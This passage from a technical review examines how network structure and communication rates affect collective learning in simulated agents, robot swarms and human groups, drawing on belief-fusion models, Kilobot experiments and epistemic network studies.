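With $\epsilon=0.2$, uncertain agents would have to make more than 1.67 observations per meeting for the population to escape from a wrong agreement. In the 2021 simulations with $r=0.01$, an agent takes part in 2% of fusions and makes an observation in 1% of steps, so $e$, the number of observations per meeting, is at most 0.5. Each right agent then leaves about 0.53 right agents behind, so the correct belief disappears. By this calculation, a well-stirred population of this size could escape only if the evidence rate exceeded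 about 0.033.

On a plain ring, the truth can prevail at a lower rate. In each step, an uncertain agent with one right neighbour and one wrong neighbour has a 1% chance of fusing with each neighbour and a 1% chance of making an observation. Its chance of becoming right is 1.8%, and its chance of becoming wrong is 1.2%, so the truth is favoured 60 to 40 at the border between the two answers, even if 90 of the other agents are wrong.

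On the lollipop network the same local effect was harmful because it let a small minority take over. Suppressing the minority quickly helps when all the evidence is in the starting opinions, because the majority is then usually right. But if evidence is still coming in, the minority may be the agents who have just learned the truth, and the same fusion rule on the same complete network quickly suppresses their opinion.

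### When a wrong agreement is stable

Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026) give a fuller theory for well-stirred populations in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*. Their model has two propositions and hence four possible states of the world. An agent's belief is the set of states it considers possible. For a single proposition, this is equivalent to the three values above, with ½ meaning that both states are possible.

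In each step, an agent that is still uncertain receives evidence with probability $r$, and any agent joins a pool for random pairing with probability $f$. When two agents fuse their beliefs, they keep only the states that both consider possible. If there are none, they keep every state that either considers possible. Liu and colleagues write equations for the shares of agents with each of the 15 possible beliefs, and work out when a population that has agreed on a wrong answer would return to it after a small disturbance.

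If the population is wrong about both propositions and both rates are low, their condition for escape reduces to $r/f>1/(1-2\epsilon)$, the same as above. If it is wrong about only one, escape is harder. For the truth to be the only stable agreement, the evidence rate must satisfy

$$r>\frac{f}{(1-\epsilon)(1+f-2\epsilon)}.$$

The condition is stricter because agents discard an observation if it contradicts everything they still consider possible. An agent that is right and certain about one proposition therefore ignores any observation that is wrong about that proposition, even if it is correct about the other. With $\epsilon=0.3$, agents that fuse in 10% of steps need evidence in more than 29% of steps. If they fuse in 50% of steps, they need evidence in more than 79%.

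Liu and colleagues find that the truth is the only stable agreement for about 70% of all combinations of the two rates when there is no noise, but for only about 30% when $\epsilon=0.3$. Making fusion less precise raises the second figure to 50%. Agents then narrow their beliefs only if the two sets overlap enough, and otherwise keep every state that either considers possible. As a result, more agents stay uncertain after a meeting and keep looking for evidence.

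Too much imprecision is also harmful. In one calculation, 97% of the population started out wrong about both propositions, the noise was 0.4, and both rates were 0.5. With precise fusion, the population settled on the wrong answer. With moderate imprecision, it reached the truth after a period when agents held many different beliefs. With high imprecision, the agents never agreed on anything. Moderate imprecision also helped in simulations with 100 to 400 agents, and it helped more in the larger populations.

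These results support the premature-agreement explanation, because they show that a well-stirred population can hold on to an early mistake and that prolonging uncertainty helps it recover. They don't show how the network affects this, and Liu and colleagues leave other networks to future work.

### Drones with few permitted partners

In the 2023 study, Crosscombe and Lawry added movement. They simulated 20 drones that had to learn the state of 126 locations, and ran each setting 50 times for at most 30,000 steps. A drone had to fly to a location to observe it, so the physical network depended on the drones' routes as well as their communication radius, which Crosscombe and Lawry varied from 20 to 100 units. Two drones could fuse their beliefs only if they were linked in both the physical network and the fixed interaction network.

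After each observation, a drone chose its next destination. The communication frequency was the probability that it would then start broadcasting its beliefs on the way. Once it started, it kept broadcasting until it had fused beliefs with one permitted partner that was also broadcasting.

Crosscombe and Lawry first kept the interaction network complete. The communication radius then hardly affected the average error, but how often the drones communicated did. Even a frequency of 0.001 brought the error below the noise level, and the best results came at 0.025. Above that, more communication made the swarm less accurate.

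The radius probably mattered so little because a drone normally fuses only once each time it starts to broadcast. A larger radius helps it find a partner sooner but doesn't give it more fusions on the same trip. Radio range was nearly irrelevant in this setting as long as every pair had permission to communicate, so modelling it more carefully may do little to correct the well-stirred assumption.

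Restricting the interaction network had a much bigger effect. With $\epsilon=0.3$, a communication frequency of 1 and a radius of 20, drones with two permitted partners ($k=2$) had a fifth of the average error of drones with 16. At a radius of 100, they had less than half. Range had thus become important, and a longer range made the swarm less accurate.

The one exception was that, with high noise and communication frequencies below 0.1, the swarm with $k=2$ did slightly worse than better-connected ones. It was also slower to converge. At a radius of 20 and a frequency of 0.2, the high-noise swarm with $k=2$ took around 25,000 steps, while the one with $k=4$ took less than 15,000 and had a slightly higher error. Networks with more links converged even sooner but made more errors. For a team searching for wildfires, the slightly lower error with $k=2$ might well not be worth another 10,000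 steps.

### Fewer partners or fewer fusions?

The drone study does not establish why the restriction worked. A drone with two permitted partners out of 19 has to wait until one of them is both in range and broadcasting. If the drones mixed at random, a drone would meet a permitted partner one eighth as often with $k=2$ as with $k=16$. The restricted swarm therefore had fewer partners per drone and probably also fewer fusions in total, and either could delay agreement.

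Several of the results are what one would expect if the number of fusions were the main cause:

- With $k=2$, a larger radius gives drones more opportunities to fuse, and the error rose with the radius.
- When drones seldom broadcast, fusions are already scarce. Restricting partners would then leave too few of them to correct mistakes, which could explain the exception at low frequencies.
- On the complete interaction network, drones became more accurate when they broadcast less often, although no pair lost its permission to communicate.

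Liu, Crosscombe and Lawry (2024) show in *Imprecise evidence in social learning* that a well-stirred population can learn more accurately, though more slowly, just by fusing less often. They simulated 100 agents learning eight propositions, and paired them at random with no network restrictions. In these runs, agents allowed for errors by treating every state that differed from their observation in up to two propositions as possible. At a noise level of 0.3 and with scarce evidence, agents who fused in less than 10% of steps reached agreement in 100 to 300 steps, with an accuracy close to 1. Agents who fused in more than 90% of steps agreed within 20 steps, but their accuracy was about 0.8.

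The choice of partner can still matter. The 2021 simulations kept the number of fusions per step the same, yet errors on a lattice with ten neighbours were one sixth of those on a random network with the same number of links. That makes the 2021 study better evidence that a network's structure matters, while the 2023 study better supports the claim that a restriction can help when robots have to travel to their evidence. A better-controlled drone experiment would adjust the communication frequency until swarms with $k=2$ and $k=16$ fused equally often, and then compare their errors.

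The practical advice also depends on which cause dominates. If the drones fuse too often, an engineer can lower the communication frequency and let every drone keep all 19 possible partners, which is safer if some drones break down. If the drones need to keep the same few partners, the engineer has to choose the pairs in advance. Crosscombe and Lawry connect their findings to Talamali and colleagues' "less is more" result for robot swarms and to earlier work on networks by Lazer and Friedman, and call for a theory of how the two networks act together.

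### Rings that beat their rate equation

No one appears to have independently replicated the three-valued simulations as of 2026, but a different model shows the same effect of rewiring. *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents who choose between a better option A and a worse option B. Supporters of an option vote for it in proportion to its quality, and $Q$ is the ratio of B's quality to A's.

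An agent then updates its opinion according to its neighbours' votes. A setting $\alpha$, called the pooling error, describes how carelessly it counts them. With $\alpha=0$ it always follows the majority of the votes, and with $\alpha=1$ it copies a single random vote. If $x$ is the share of votes for A, the agent adopts A with probability

$$P_\alpha(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-2x)^\alpha & \text{if } x\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12+\tfrac12(2x-1)^\alpha & \text{if } x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

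On the complete network, the share $a$ of agents who favour A follows the rate equation

$$\frac{da}{dt}=P_\alpha\!\left(\frac{a}{a+Q(1-a)}\right)-a.$$

When hardly anyone favours A, its share of the votes is about $a/Q$ and the chance of adopting it is about $\alpha a/Q$. Support for A therefore grows from a small start only if $\alpha>Q$. If B is 90% as good as A ($Q=0.9$), the population can abandon a consensus on B only if agents are nearly as careless as simple copiers. Agents who count votes carefully agree quickly, but they can get stuck on the worse option because they adopt whichever option has more votes.

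Simulations of 500 agents on the complete network matched this equation well. Reina and colleagues then extended the theory to allow for each agent's number of links, while still assuming that neighbours are random members of the population. This version worked for random networks, but on ring lattices with four or six links per agent, the simulated agents chose the better option over a much wider range of $\alpha$ and $Q$ than it predicted.

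To find out why, Reina and colleagues rewired the lattice in which each agent had six links, keeping the number at six for every agent. The more links they rewired, the better the results agreed with the theory, so random rewiring removed the accuracy that the ring had gained. This comparison is stricter than Crosscombe and Lawry's, because the Watts–Strogatz procedure they used also gives some agents more links than others.

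The two studies use different rules. Reina and colleagues' agents don't collect noisy evidence or become uncertain, so stopping the search too soon can't explain their mistakes. In both models, an opinion with an early lead can take over a well-mixed population, but on a ring it has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. This suggests that the benefit of a regular lattice doesn't depend on the details of the three-valued fusion rule.

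The results disagree about speed. In networks where some agents had many more links than others, Reina and colleagues found the usual trade-off, with sparser networks more accurate but somewhat slower. On rings, fewer links made the agents both faster and more accurate. The speed result for rings may be misleading, because the simulations ended after 50,000 steps and a run that hadn't reached a decision by then has no decision time. If the slowest runs on the sparse rings were cut off this way, the average would leave them out and make these rings look faster. Even so, the finding is at least a reason not to treat the slowdown in Crosscombe and Lawry's simulations as a general law.

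### Where more links help

Agents sometimes learn better with more links. In Kilobot experiments by March-Pons and colleagues, a longer communication range gave robots more neighbours and made their decisions more accurate, because isolated groups were less likely to settle on the worse site.

*Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (2026) reports that more links consistently improved agents' collective performance when they shared information at a fixed rate. When the agents' willingness to share could evolve, networks with only four links per agent did best. Having few links helped because of how it affected the incentive to share, which is a different mechanism from premature agreement.

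Sometimes the network makes little difference. In *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022), 100 simulated robots with noisy sensors estimated how common a feature was in their environment. They were about as accurate on a ring as on a scale-free network, in which a few robots have many links. Median errors were below 0.05. The robots on the ring often reached an accurate decision sooner.

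A loss of accuracy at high levels of communication also doesn't have to come from the network. In *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026), accuracy dropped suddenly when the weight that agents gave to each other's messages was within a certain range. This happened on lattices and random networks, and the drop could persist on a complete network, where every agent communicates with every other. Someone who observed the drop only on a complete network might easily attribute it to that network structure.

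Random links can be harmless too if agents form their own view before they hear from others. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (2014) proves that a large population very probably agrees on the truth in certain sparse "expander" networks, which have few links per agent but no badly connected groups. Many sparse random networks are expanders. The theorem assumes that each agent has an independent signal that is more likely right than wrong. In Crosscombe and Lawry's model, by contrast, an agent that hears an answer early never makes its own observation, so the population loses that agent's evidence.

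In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), human participants made decisions one after another, using a private signal and the decisions of some of those before them. Each misleading signal among the first fifth of participants reduced the accuracy of the last fifth by 2.5 percentage points more in dense networks than in sparse ones. Participants in the dense networks also agreed with each other slightly more. The effect on accuracy is modest, but its direction is consistent with premature agreement.

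Nobody seems to have measured premature agreement directly in the three-valued model. A study could record how many independent observations contributed to each agent's belief when the population settles, and check whether this number predicts the error across values of $k$ and $\rho$. It would also be worth letting agents keep observing propositions they are already certain about. They could then discover that they had all agreed on something false, but each would have to spread the same number of observations over all 100 propositions instead of concentrating on the few still in doubt. It is an open question whether the complete network would remain less accurate under that rule.

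## Robot swarms in a changing environment

In Crosscombe and Lawry's simulations, the correct answer stayed the same while the agents searched for it. A swarm that monitors a forest fire has a harder job, because the place that most needs attention can change after the robots have agreed on one. *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021) studied whether a swarm that has settled on the best available site will switch to a better one that appears later. Robots with a short communication range switched, whereas robots that could receive messages from the entire swarm tended to stay with the old site.

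### What each robot senses and hears

The robots were Kilobots, which Valentini and colleagues also used in their test with 100 robots. They wandered around an arena one metre square with up to three sites, each with a quality between 0 and 1. An overhead camera system sent each robot its position and, when it came within 20 centimetres of a site, a reading of the site's quality with a standard error of 0.1.

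Each robot remembers only one site. Every half second, it broadcasts that site's location with a probability equal to the quality it measured, so a robot supporting a site rated 0.8 sends, on average, four messages for every three sent by a robot supporting a site rated 0.6. The message doesn't include the quality, so the receiver has to measure it for itself.

Every two seconds, a robot acts on one of the messages it has received, as in the voter model. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its opinion, stops broadcasting and heads for that site, which is a form of cross-inhibition. It keeps listening on the way, and changes course if a later message names another site. It starts broadcasting again only after reaching a site and measuring it.

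Robots can also discover sites by themselves. Under the "compare" rule, a robot that finds a site noticeably better than its own adopts it with a probability equal to the new site's quality. Under the simpler "resample" rule, the robot doesn't compare sites, but it considers a different one only 1% of the time. Without one of these rules, a swarm that had unanimously chosen one site could never switch to another.

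### From range to links

The number of links depends on both range and density. If $N$ robots are spread evenly over an area $\mathcal{A}$, a robot with range $r$ has on average

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\pi r^2}{\mathcal{A}}$$

others within range. For 50 robots in this arena with a range of 10 centimetres, that is 1.5, and about one robot in five has nobody in range at any moment. Doubling the range quadruples the number of links, and doubling the number of robots roughly doubles it.

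In the simulations, every robot favoured a site of quality 0.7 when a site of quality 0.8 appeared. Talamali and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for up to 60,000 steps, and counted a swarm as having adapted if average support for the new site over the last 5,000 steps was above 80%. The probability of adapting fell as either the communication range or the number of robots increased. When every robot could communicate with every other, no swarm of more than ten robots adapted. Extremely short ranges slowed adaptation, so intermediate ranges were best. The same pattern appeared when robots followed the majority of the messages they received instead of picking one.

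The physical experiments used 50 Kilobots, an old site of quality 0.6 and a new one of quality 0.8, with six runs at each communication range. The swarm adapted in all six runs with a range of 10 centimetres, but did not adapt reliably with global communication. At 10 centimetres, the robots' links did not join the whole swarm into one network at any given moment. By Talamali and colleagues' figures, that would take about 4.5 links per robot, or a range of about 17 centimetres. Instead, the robots carried opinions from group to group as they moved.

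Short-range swarms also coped with other changes. In 80-minute runs, the best site disappeared after 20 minutes, and the two remaining sites swapped qualities after 40. The disappearance was the easiest change to handle, because robots supporting that site measured a quality of zero when they returned to it and stopped broadcasting.

Kilobots cannot transmit across a metre, so the overhead system simulated global communication. Every two seconds it sent the robots the number of supporters for each site, and each robot drew one message at random, weighted by the number of supporters and the site's quality. This gave every robot a random partner from the whole population, so the swarm with global communication, which failed, was the better mixed of the two. The swarms also differed in how often robots could receive messages. A robot with global communication could draw one every two seconds,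 while a short-range robot received none when it was alone. The simulations isolate the effect of range better because they varied nothing else.

### How the majority suppresses a discovery

Suppose one robot out of 50 discovers the new site, and every robot can hear all the others. The other 49 support the old site, so the next message the discoverer receives is certain to favour the old site. Within two seconds, the discoverer stops sending messages and heads back.

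It may have had some influence by then. Each of the other 49 robots acts on one message, and the chance that this came from the discoverer is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+48\times0.6}\approx 2.7\%.$$

On average, 1.3 robots set off for the new site, but they can't recruit others until they get there. A robot half a metre from the site has to travel 30 centimetres before it can sense the site, which takes a Kilobot about 30 seconds. In that time it acts on about 15 more messages, nearly all for the old site, so it will probably turn round before it arrives.

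At a communication range of 10 centimetres, the robot that discovers the new site often has no other robot nearby to contradict it, so it keeps broadcasting. When it meets a single robot, that robot hears only its message and has a fair chance of reaching the new site without hearing from the majority. Once there, the second robot becomes a recruiter too. Support can build up this way until the new site's supporters are no longer heavily outnumbered.

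Talamali and colleagues also followed individual discoveries in 1,000 simulated runs for each range. With a long range, a discovery either spread quickly or, much more often, died out. With a short range, it spread slowly but seldom failed. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* says that short-range swarms adapt much quicker. These results are compatible with that claim, because a swarm with many links may have to wait through many failed discoveries before one spreads.

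### How messages enter the rate equations

The simplest of Talamali and colleagues' rate equations is for robots that compare sites and switch directly to a site they hear about. Let $x$ be the share of robots in favour of the new site and $y=1-x$ the share in favour of the old one, with qualities $q_x$ and $q_y$. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=d\,y+\frac{m y}{1+m y}\,q_x x-\frac{m x}{1+m x}\,q_y y,\qquad m=\frac{c\,\pi r^2N}{\mathcal{A}}.$$

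The first term is for robots that discover the new site themselves, at rate $d$. The second is for robots that supporters of the new site recruit, and the third is for robots that supporters of the old site win back. The constant $c$ depends on how the robots move. If $c = 1$, $m$ is roughly the average number of robots within range.

When $m$ is small, the two fractions are close to $my$ and $mx$, and the equation becomes

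$$\frac{dx}{dt}=d\,y+m\,(q_x-q_y)\,xy.$$

This is Parker's equation for recruitment, with discovery added. The right-hand side is positive as long as any robot still favours the old site, so the whole swarm always ends up favouring the new site, and more links only make this happen sooner.

When $m$ is large, the fractions level off at 1. Each message from a recruiter then reaches about $m$ robots, but each of them receives about $m$ messages and acts on only one. The recruiter therefore recruits $m\times 1/m$, or about one robot per message, however many can hear it. Talamali and colleagues took the formula from ecology, where it describes predators that can eat only a limited amount of prey, even when prey is plentiful.

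The table shows the full equation's results for 50 robots when 10% of them favour the new site. The qualities are 0.8 and 0.6, the sensing range is 20 centimetres, and $c=1$, as in Talamali and colleagues' plots, which makes $d$ about 0.1.

| Change in the new site's share per unit of time | Range 10 cm ($m=1.6$) | Range 50 cm ($m=39$) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | +0.090 | +0.090 |
| Recruited from the old site | +0.047 | +0.078 |
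| Won back by the old site | −0.073 | −0.430 |
| Total | +0.064 | −0.262 |

With 25 times as many links, the new site recruits 66% more robots but loses almost six times as many. With these values, the swarm gets stuck once $m$ exceeds about 3.5, or a range of about 15 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, the new site would need about 19 of the 50 supporters before its share could keep growing. The exact figures depend on $c$, which nobody measured independently, so the predicted direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

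### Links and mixing are separate variables

These equations treat the robots as evenly spread and do not track which ones are near each other, so they make the well-stirred assumption. They still predict that a longer range can prevent adaptation, which means that more simultaneous links do not always help.

The number of links matters when agents broadcast, because an agent with more neighbours receives messages more often and each message competes with more others. It makes no difference when agents meet in pairs and their neighbours keep changing at random, as the reshuffled ring showed. A model of a swarm like this one therefore needs to specify the number of simultaneous links as well as how the population mixes.

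However, the equation exaggerates the losses. Suppose a fully linked swarm has five supporters of the new site and 45 of the old, and each robot copies one message drawn at random, as above. On average, 5.9 robots switch to the new site and 4.5 leave it, so the new site gains support. Reina and colleagues' equation for agents who copy a single random vote likewise predicts that the better option wins from any starting point. In the table, though, the new site loses the equivalent of 21.5 robots per unit of time, although it has only five. The formula limits how many robots each supporter of the old site can win back, but does not account for all 45 competing for the same five robots.

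Competition between messages is therefore not enough to explain why the swarm gets stuck. Part of the explanation is probably that new recruits are silent until they have visited the site. Another part may be cross-inhibition, which all the simulated and real robots used. Let $z$ be the share of silent robots that are waiting to be recruited. If recruitment never levels off and silent robots commit at once, the equations are

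$$\frac{dx}{dt}=d\,y+m\,q_x xz-m\,q_y xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-d\,y+m\,q_y yz-m\,q_x xy.$$

Talamali and colleagues state that classical equations of this kind would not show the swarm getting stuck. That is correct for direct switching, but not for cross-inhibition. With the values in the table, the new site takes over at a communication range of 10 centimetres, but at 50 centimetres its support settles below 1%. The majority makes dissenters uncommitted and then recruits most of them. Only discovery counteracts this, and a longer communication range doesn't speed up discovery. An ordinary well-stirred model can therefore predict the effect if it includes the right rule for changing opinions.

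Cross-inhibition did best in the experiments of Zakir and colleagues because it keeps a swarm committed to its majority opinion. This stability becomes a drawback when that opinion is out of date and the outside information is correct.

### Slow recruits

Aust, Talamali and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring*, tested the role of the delay with a task in which recruits don't have to travel. In their simulations, 50 Kilobots moved over a one-by-two-metre floor of blue and yellow tiles and had to agree on the more common colour. All the robots started in favour of blue, although yellow had just become more common. A robot's opinion had no effect on where it went, so sharing an opinion didn't bring robots together.

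A newly recruited robot estimates how common its colour is by sampling the floor at intervals, and broadcasts more often as its count builds up. Aust and colleagues varied the number of samples or the time between them to control how long a recruit took to become an effective recruiter. They ran each setting 30 times and gave the swarm 40 minutes to adapt.

When sampling took a minute (15 samples, four seconds apart), a longer range again made swarms less likely to adapt. As sampling got quicker, this effect gradually disappeared, and well-connected swarms could adapt too. This is good evidence that many links are harmful because recruitment is slow. However, quicker sampling also lets robots discover the change for themselves more often. In Aust and colleagues' rate equation, the sampling time divides both the discovery and recruitment terms, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the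 two effects.

Quick sampling caused the opposite problem in swarms with few links, which then failed to adapt. Noise is one obvious reason, since an estimate from 15 independent samples has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, while the colours' shares of the floor differed by about five points in the hardest version of the task.

Aust and colleagues separated the effects of noise and delay by replacing the tile counts with readings whose error they could set directly. When the readings had no error, sparsely connected swarms adapted however soon recruits began recruiting others. When the error had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, they adapted only if recruits waited a long time first, even though the wait no longer made their readings more accurate. Aust and colleagues call this "slower is faster" but can't explain it mathematically, because their equations leave out noise.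 An engineer therefore needs to know how quickly and accurately the robots measure their surroundings before choosing a communication range.

### When more links help

Additional links are also more useful if robots share raw observations instead of opinions. Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, simulated robots that exchange individual readings of black and white tiles. Each robot combines its own readings with those it receives, and starts over when it detects that the mixture of tiles has changed. An additional link therefore brings in new evidence, whereas in Talamali and colleagues' swarm it usually brought in one more vote for the old site.

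Siemensma and colleagues compared five robots that could all hear each other with eight robots whose range was three body lengths. The majority colour changed halfway through each 20-minute run, and there were 100 runs per setting. These are the average delays for their own detection method, which keeps a running total of how far new readings depart from the expected mixture:

| Share of white tiles, before and after | Delay, all robots linked | Delay, short range |
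|---|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 20 seconds | 62 seconds |
| 60% to 40% | 49 seconds | 147 seconds |
| 55% to 45% | 131 seconds | 214 seconds |

They also tested two older methods. Across the three methods and three sizes of change, the fully linked robots were faster in eight of nine comparisons. The short-range group had more robots, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of range, but the extra robots should, if anything, have helped that group.

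Sharing conclusions can still cause false detections. In one of the older methods, robots also reset their estimates when enough neighbours had reset theirs. With the largest change, 97% of detections were genuine at short range, but only 20% were genuine when all the robots were linked. Siemensma and colleagues attribute the drop to frequent false resets.

Many links also help when a swarm has to reach agreement for the first time and any common choice will do. In *DANCeRS* (2025), simulated robots with a longer range needed fewer rounds of communication to settle on the same option. A range can also be too short for information to reach the whole swarm, although March-Pons and colleagues found that movement lowers the range needed. When Talamali and colleagues simulated robots without measurement noise, those that never communicated always found the new site, and did so fastest. With noise,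 robots that didn't communicate could no longer reach a consensus on it.

Clustering in the environment causes a different kind of error. Siemensma and colleagues rearranged randomly placed tiles into stripes or diagonals while keeping 56% of them white. All three methods became less accurate, probably because robots took several readings in a row from the same patch and mistook them for a change in the whole floor. Robots made fewer of these mistakes if they travelled further between readings whenever their recent ones looked too similar. Parker's proposal to space out a robot's questions to its teammates relies on the same principle, but here the readings of the floor need to be independent.

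## Groups of people and scientists searching for solutions

Too many links kept some robot swarms at an outdated site, and since 2007 researchers have argued about whether too many links also hinder human groups. Some argue that a group whose members can all see each other's results will settle early on a mediocre answer. Others cite experiments in which better-connected groups found better answers.

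The dispute matters for the well-stirred assumption because news travels much faster in a well-stirred population than on a ring. If fast communication makes groups less accurate, a well-stirred model will overstate the speed and understate the accuracy of a real group with sparser contacts. In most of the models in this dispute, news spreads even faster because each agent sees all its neighbours at once.

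### Copying on a rugged landscape

David Lazer and Allan Friedman argued against fast networks in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They simulated 100 agents looking for good solutions to the same problem. Each solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible solutions. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so a change that improves one solution may make another worse. Researchers picture the solutions' scores as heights on a rugged landscape with many peaks, where a peak is a solution that no single change can improve.

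In each round, an agent looks at its neighbours' solutions. If the best of them scores higher than its own, the agent copies it. Otherwise the agent changes one of its choices at random and keeps the change if the score goes up.

On a complete network, the agents start with a hundred different solutions, and after one round almost all of them have the same one. They then improve quickly, because a hundred agents are testing the 20 possible changes at once, but they soon reach a nearby peak and stop, with no different solutions left to copy. On a line, where each agent sees only the agents on either side, the best solution moves one place per round in each direction. Agents further away have time to climb other peaks, and the best solution they find eventually spreads to everyone.

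Suppose a single climb has a 5% chance of ending on the highest peak. Agents on a complete network make little more than one climb between them. If agents on a line finish ten separate climbs before copying ends them, they have about a 40% chance of finding the highest peak. The real gap would be smaller, because the best of a hundred random solutions is probably a better place to start than most. On a landscape with only one peak, all agents reach the top on any connected network, and extra links only save time.

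Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, found the same pattern with 16 agents on a different rugged landscape, averaging over 1,000 runs. When agents could only copy or climb, those in a line did better than those in a complete network. The best solution found in the complete network was even worse than the best found by 16 agents who didn't communicate. Copying did raise the average agent's score, so its value depends on whether a group needs one excellent solution or a good one for every member.

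### Four researchers and two treatments

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) describes another way a well-connected group can go wrong. Doctors have an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They only get evidence about the new treatment when some of them use it. If they all go back to the old one, they get no more evidence and never find out whether that was a mistake.

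Zollman's example has four researchers, who begin with different beliefs about whether the new treatment is better. C and D think it probably is, so they test it, while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment really is better, but each experiment has a 40% chance of suggesting otherwise, and this time both do. Such a result is 0.4/0.6 times as likely if the new treatment is better as it is if the treatment is worse. By Bayes's rule, a researcher who sees $m$ of these results ends up with

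$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{m}.$$

D starts with a belief of 0.66 (odds of 1.94). Two bad results cut the odds to 0.86 (a belief of 0.46), and D gives up. The table compares a complete network with a ring on which C and D sit opposite each other and so don't see each other's results.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After one round, complete network | After one round, ring |
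|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

On the complete network, all four now prefer the old treatment and the better one is lost. The chance of two misleading results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. On the ring, D has seen only one bad result and carries on. (Zollman gives D's belief in this case as 0.5621, but the formula gives 0.564.)

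The ring doesn't guarantee that the group will keep testing the new treatment. One more bad result would make D stop too, while B needs to see D's good results outnumber the bad by three before trying it. If every later experiment also has a 60% chance of a good result, D has a 42% chance of persuading B before giving up. If C and D sit next to each other, they see each other's results and both give up after the first round, just as on the complete network.

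In the long run, the complete network fails with probability $(0.4/0.6)^2$, or 44%. All four researchers see the same evidence, so the group stops trying the better treatment when D does, which happens once bad results outnumber good ones by two. If the four never communicated, C would stop with probability 2/3 and D with probability 4/9. Their results would be independent, so both would stop only 30% of the time. But A and B would never try the better treatment, so the group needs some communication to spread what C and D learn.

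### Reliable rings and fast complete networks

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. They had proved that an infinite line of agents always learns which action is better, under mild conditions on the starting beliefs. This is no longer guaranteed if everyone on the line can also see a small "royal family", because unlucky results in the family can then mislead everyone at once.

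In Zollman's version, the old action succeeds half the time and the new one 50.1% of the time. Agents know that the new action's success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with random beliefs, choose the action that looks better, and update their beliefs using their own results and their neighbours'. A run ends when everyone has chosen the old action, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

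Zollman compared a ring, a complete network and a "wheel", which is a ring with one member linked to everybody. In 10,000 runs at each size, the ring was the most reliable but the slowest, and the complete network was the fastest but the least reliable. Zollman also tried every connected network of three to six agents. With six agents, success rates ranged from 80% to 90% depending on the network, and successful runs took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average. The share of possible links that a network contained predicted its success better than any other common measure.

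The cause is a form of premature agreement, as it was among the simulated agents with noisy sensors. When only one of six agents was still trying the new action, the chance that nobody would be trying it a round later was almost three times as high in the complete network as in the most reliable network. The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 100 runs of each network.

All these failures occur when the new action is better. If the old action is better, every network eventually returns to it, and more links make it return sooner. If a community's new treatments were improvements half the time, the difference in accuracy would therefore be only half what Zollman reports.

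### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote that the three networks ranked in the same order whatever the settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) checked this over a much wider range of settings, running the model at least 10,000 times for each. They varied the success rate of the better action from 50.1% to 70%, and the group size from 4 to 100. The complete network was never more accurate than the ring, but the ring's advantage shrank and then vanished as problems became easier.

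With ten agents who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was already below two percentage points when the better action succeeded 51% of the time. From 52.5% upwards there was no difference. A few calculations from the model's assumptions show why such small changes matter:

| True success rate of the new action | Chance that 1,000 trials show fewer than 500 successes | Factor by which an average result multiplies the odds on the truth |
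|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 1.008 |
| 51% | 25% | 2.2 |
| 52.5% | 5% | about 150 |

When the success rate is 50.1%, a researcher learns almost nothing from a thousand trials, and runs of misleading results are common. When it is 52.5%, a single average result nearly settles the question, so there are few misleading results for a sparse network to keep from spreading.

The ring's advantage grew with smaller batches of trials, because agents more often acted on a short run of misleading results, and shrank with larger groups. With 100 agents and a success rate of 50.1%, agents in the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations and those in the ring in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. If a round were a month of research, a group connected in a ring would take about 165 years instead of 20 months to avoid a failure rate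 of less than 1%.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links help only in small groups with little data and closely matched options. They also point out that the remedy is odd because it withholds data from researchers just when data are scarce. A group could instead require more evidence before it abandons a theory, or have some members keep testing the one that looks worse. This is a good objection to cutting links as policy, but the problem remains for anyone modelling a group without such safeguards.

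Experimenting with both options can reverse the ranking of the networks. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied groups of eight agents who usually chose the action with the better record but sometimes tried the other. Groups connected in a ring earned more on average when agents seldom experimented, while completely connected groups earned more when agents experimented often. Rosenstock and colleagues confirmed both results, using exploration rates of 5% and 35%, and found that both differences shrank when the better action was easier to identify. A group that never stops testing can recover from an early mistake, so it can use the extra information from more links with less risk.

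### Experiments with people

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested these ideas in 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people. Over 15 rounds, the players searched a hidden landscape for its most valuable spot, and could see where their neighbours had looked and what they had scored. Networked groups did better than people searching alone, because good finds spread. Networks with short paths between players also did better than those with long paths, although Mason and Watts had chosen a landscape with features that theorists expected to favour long paths.

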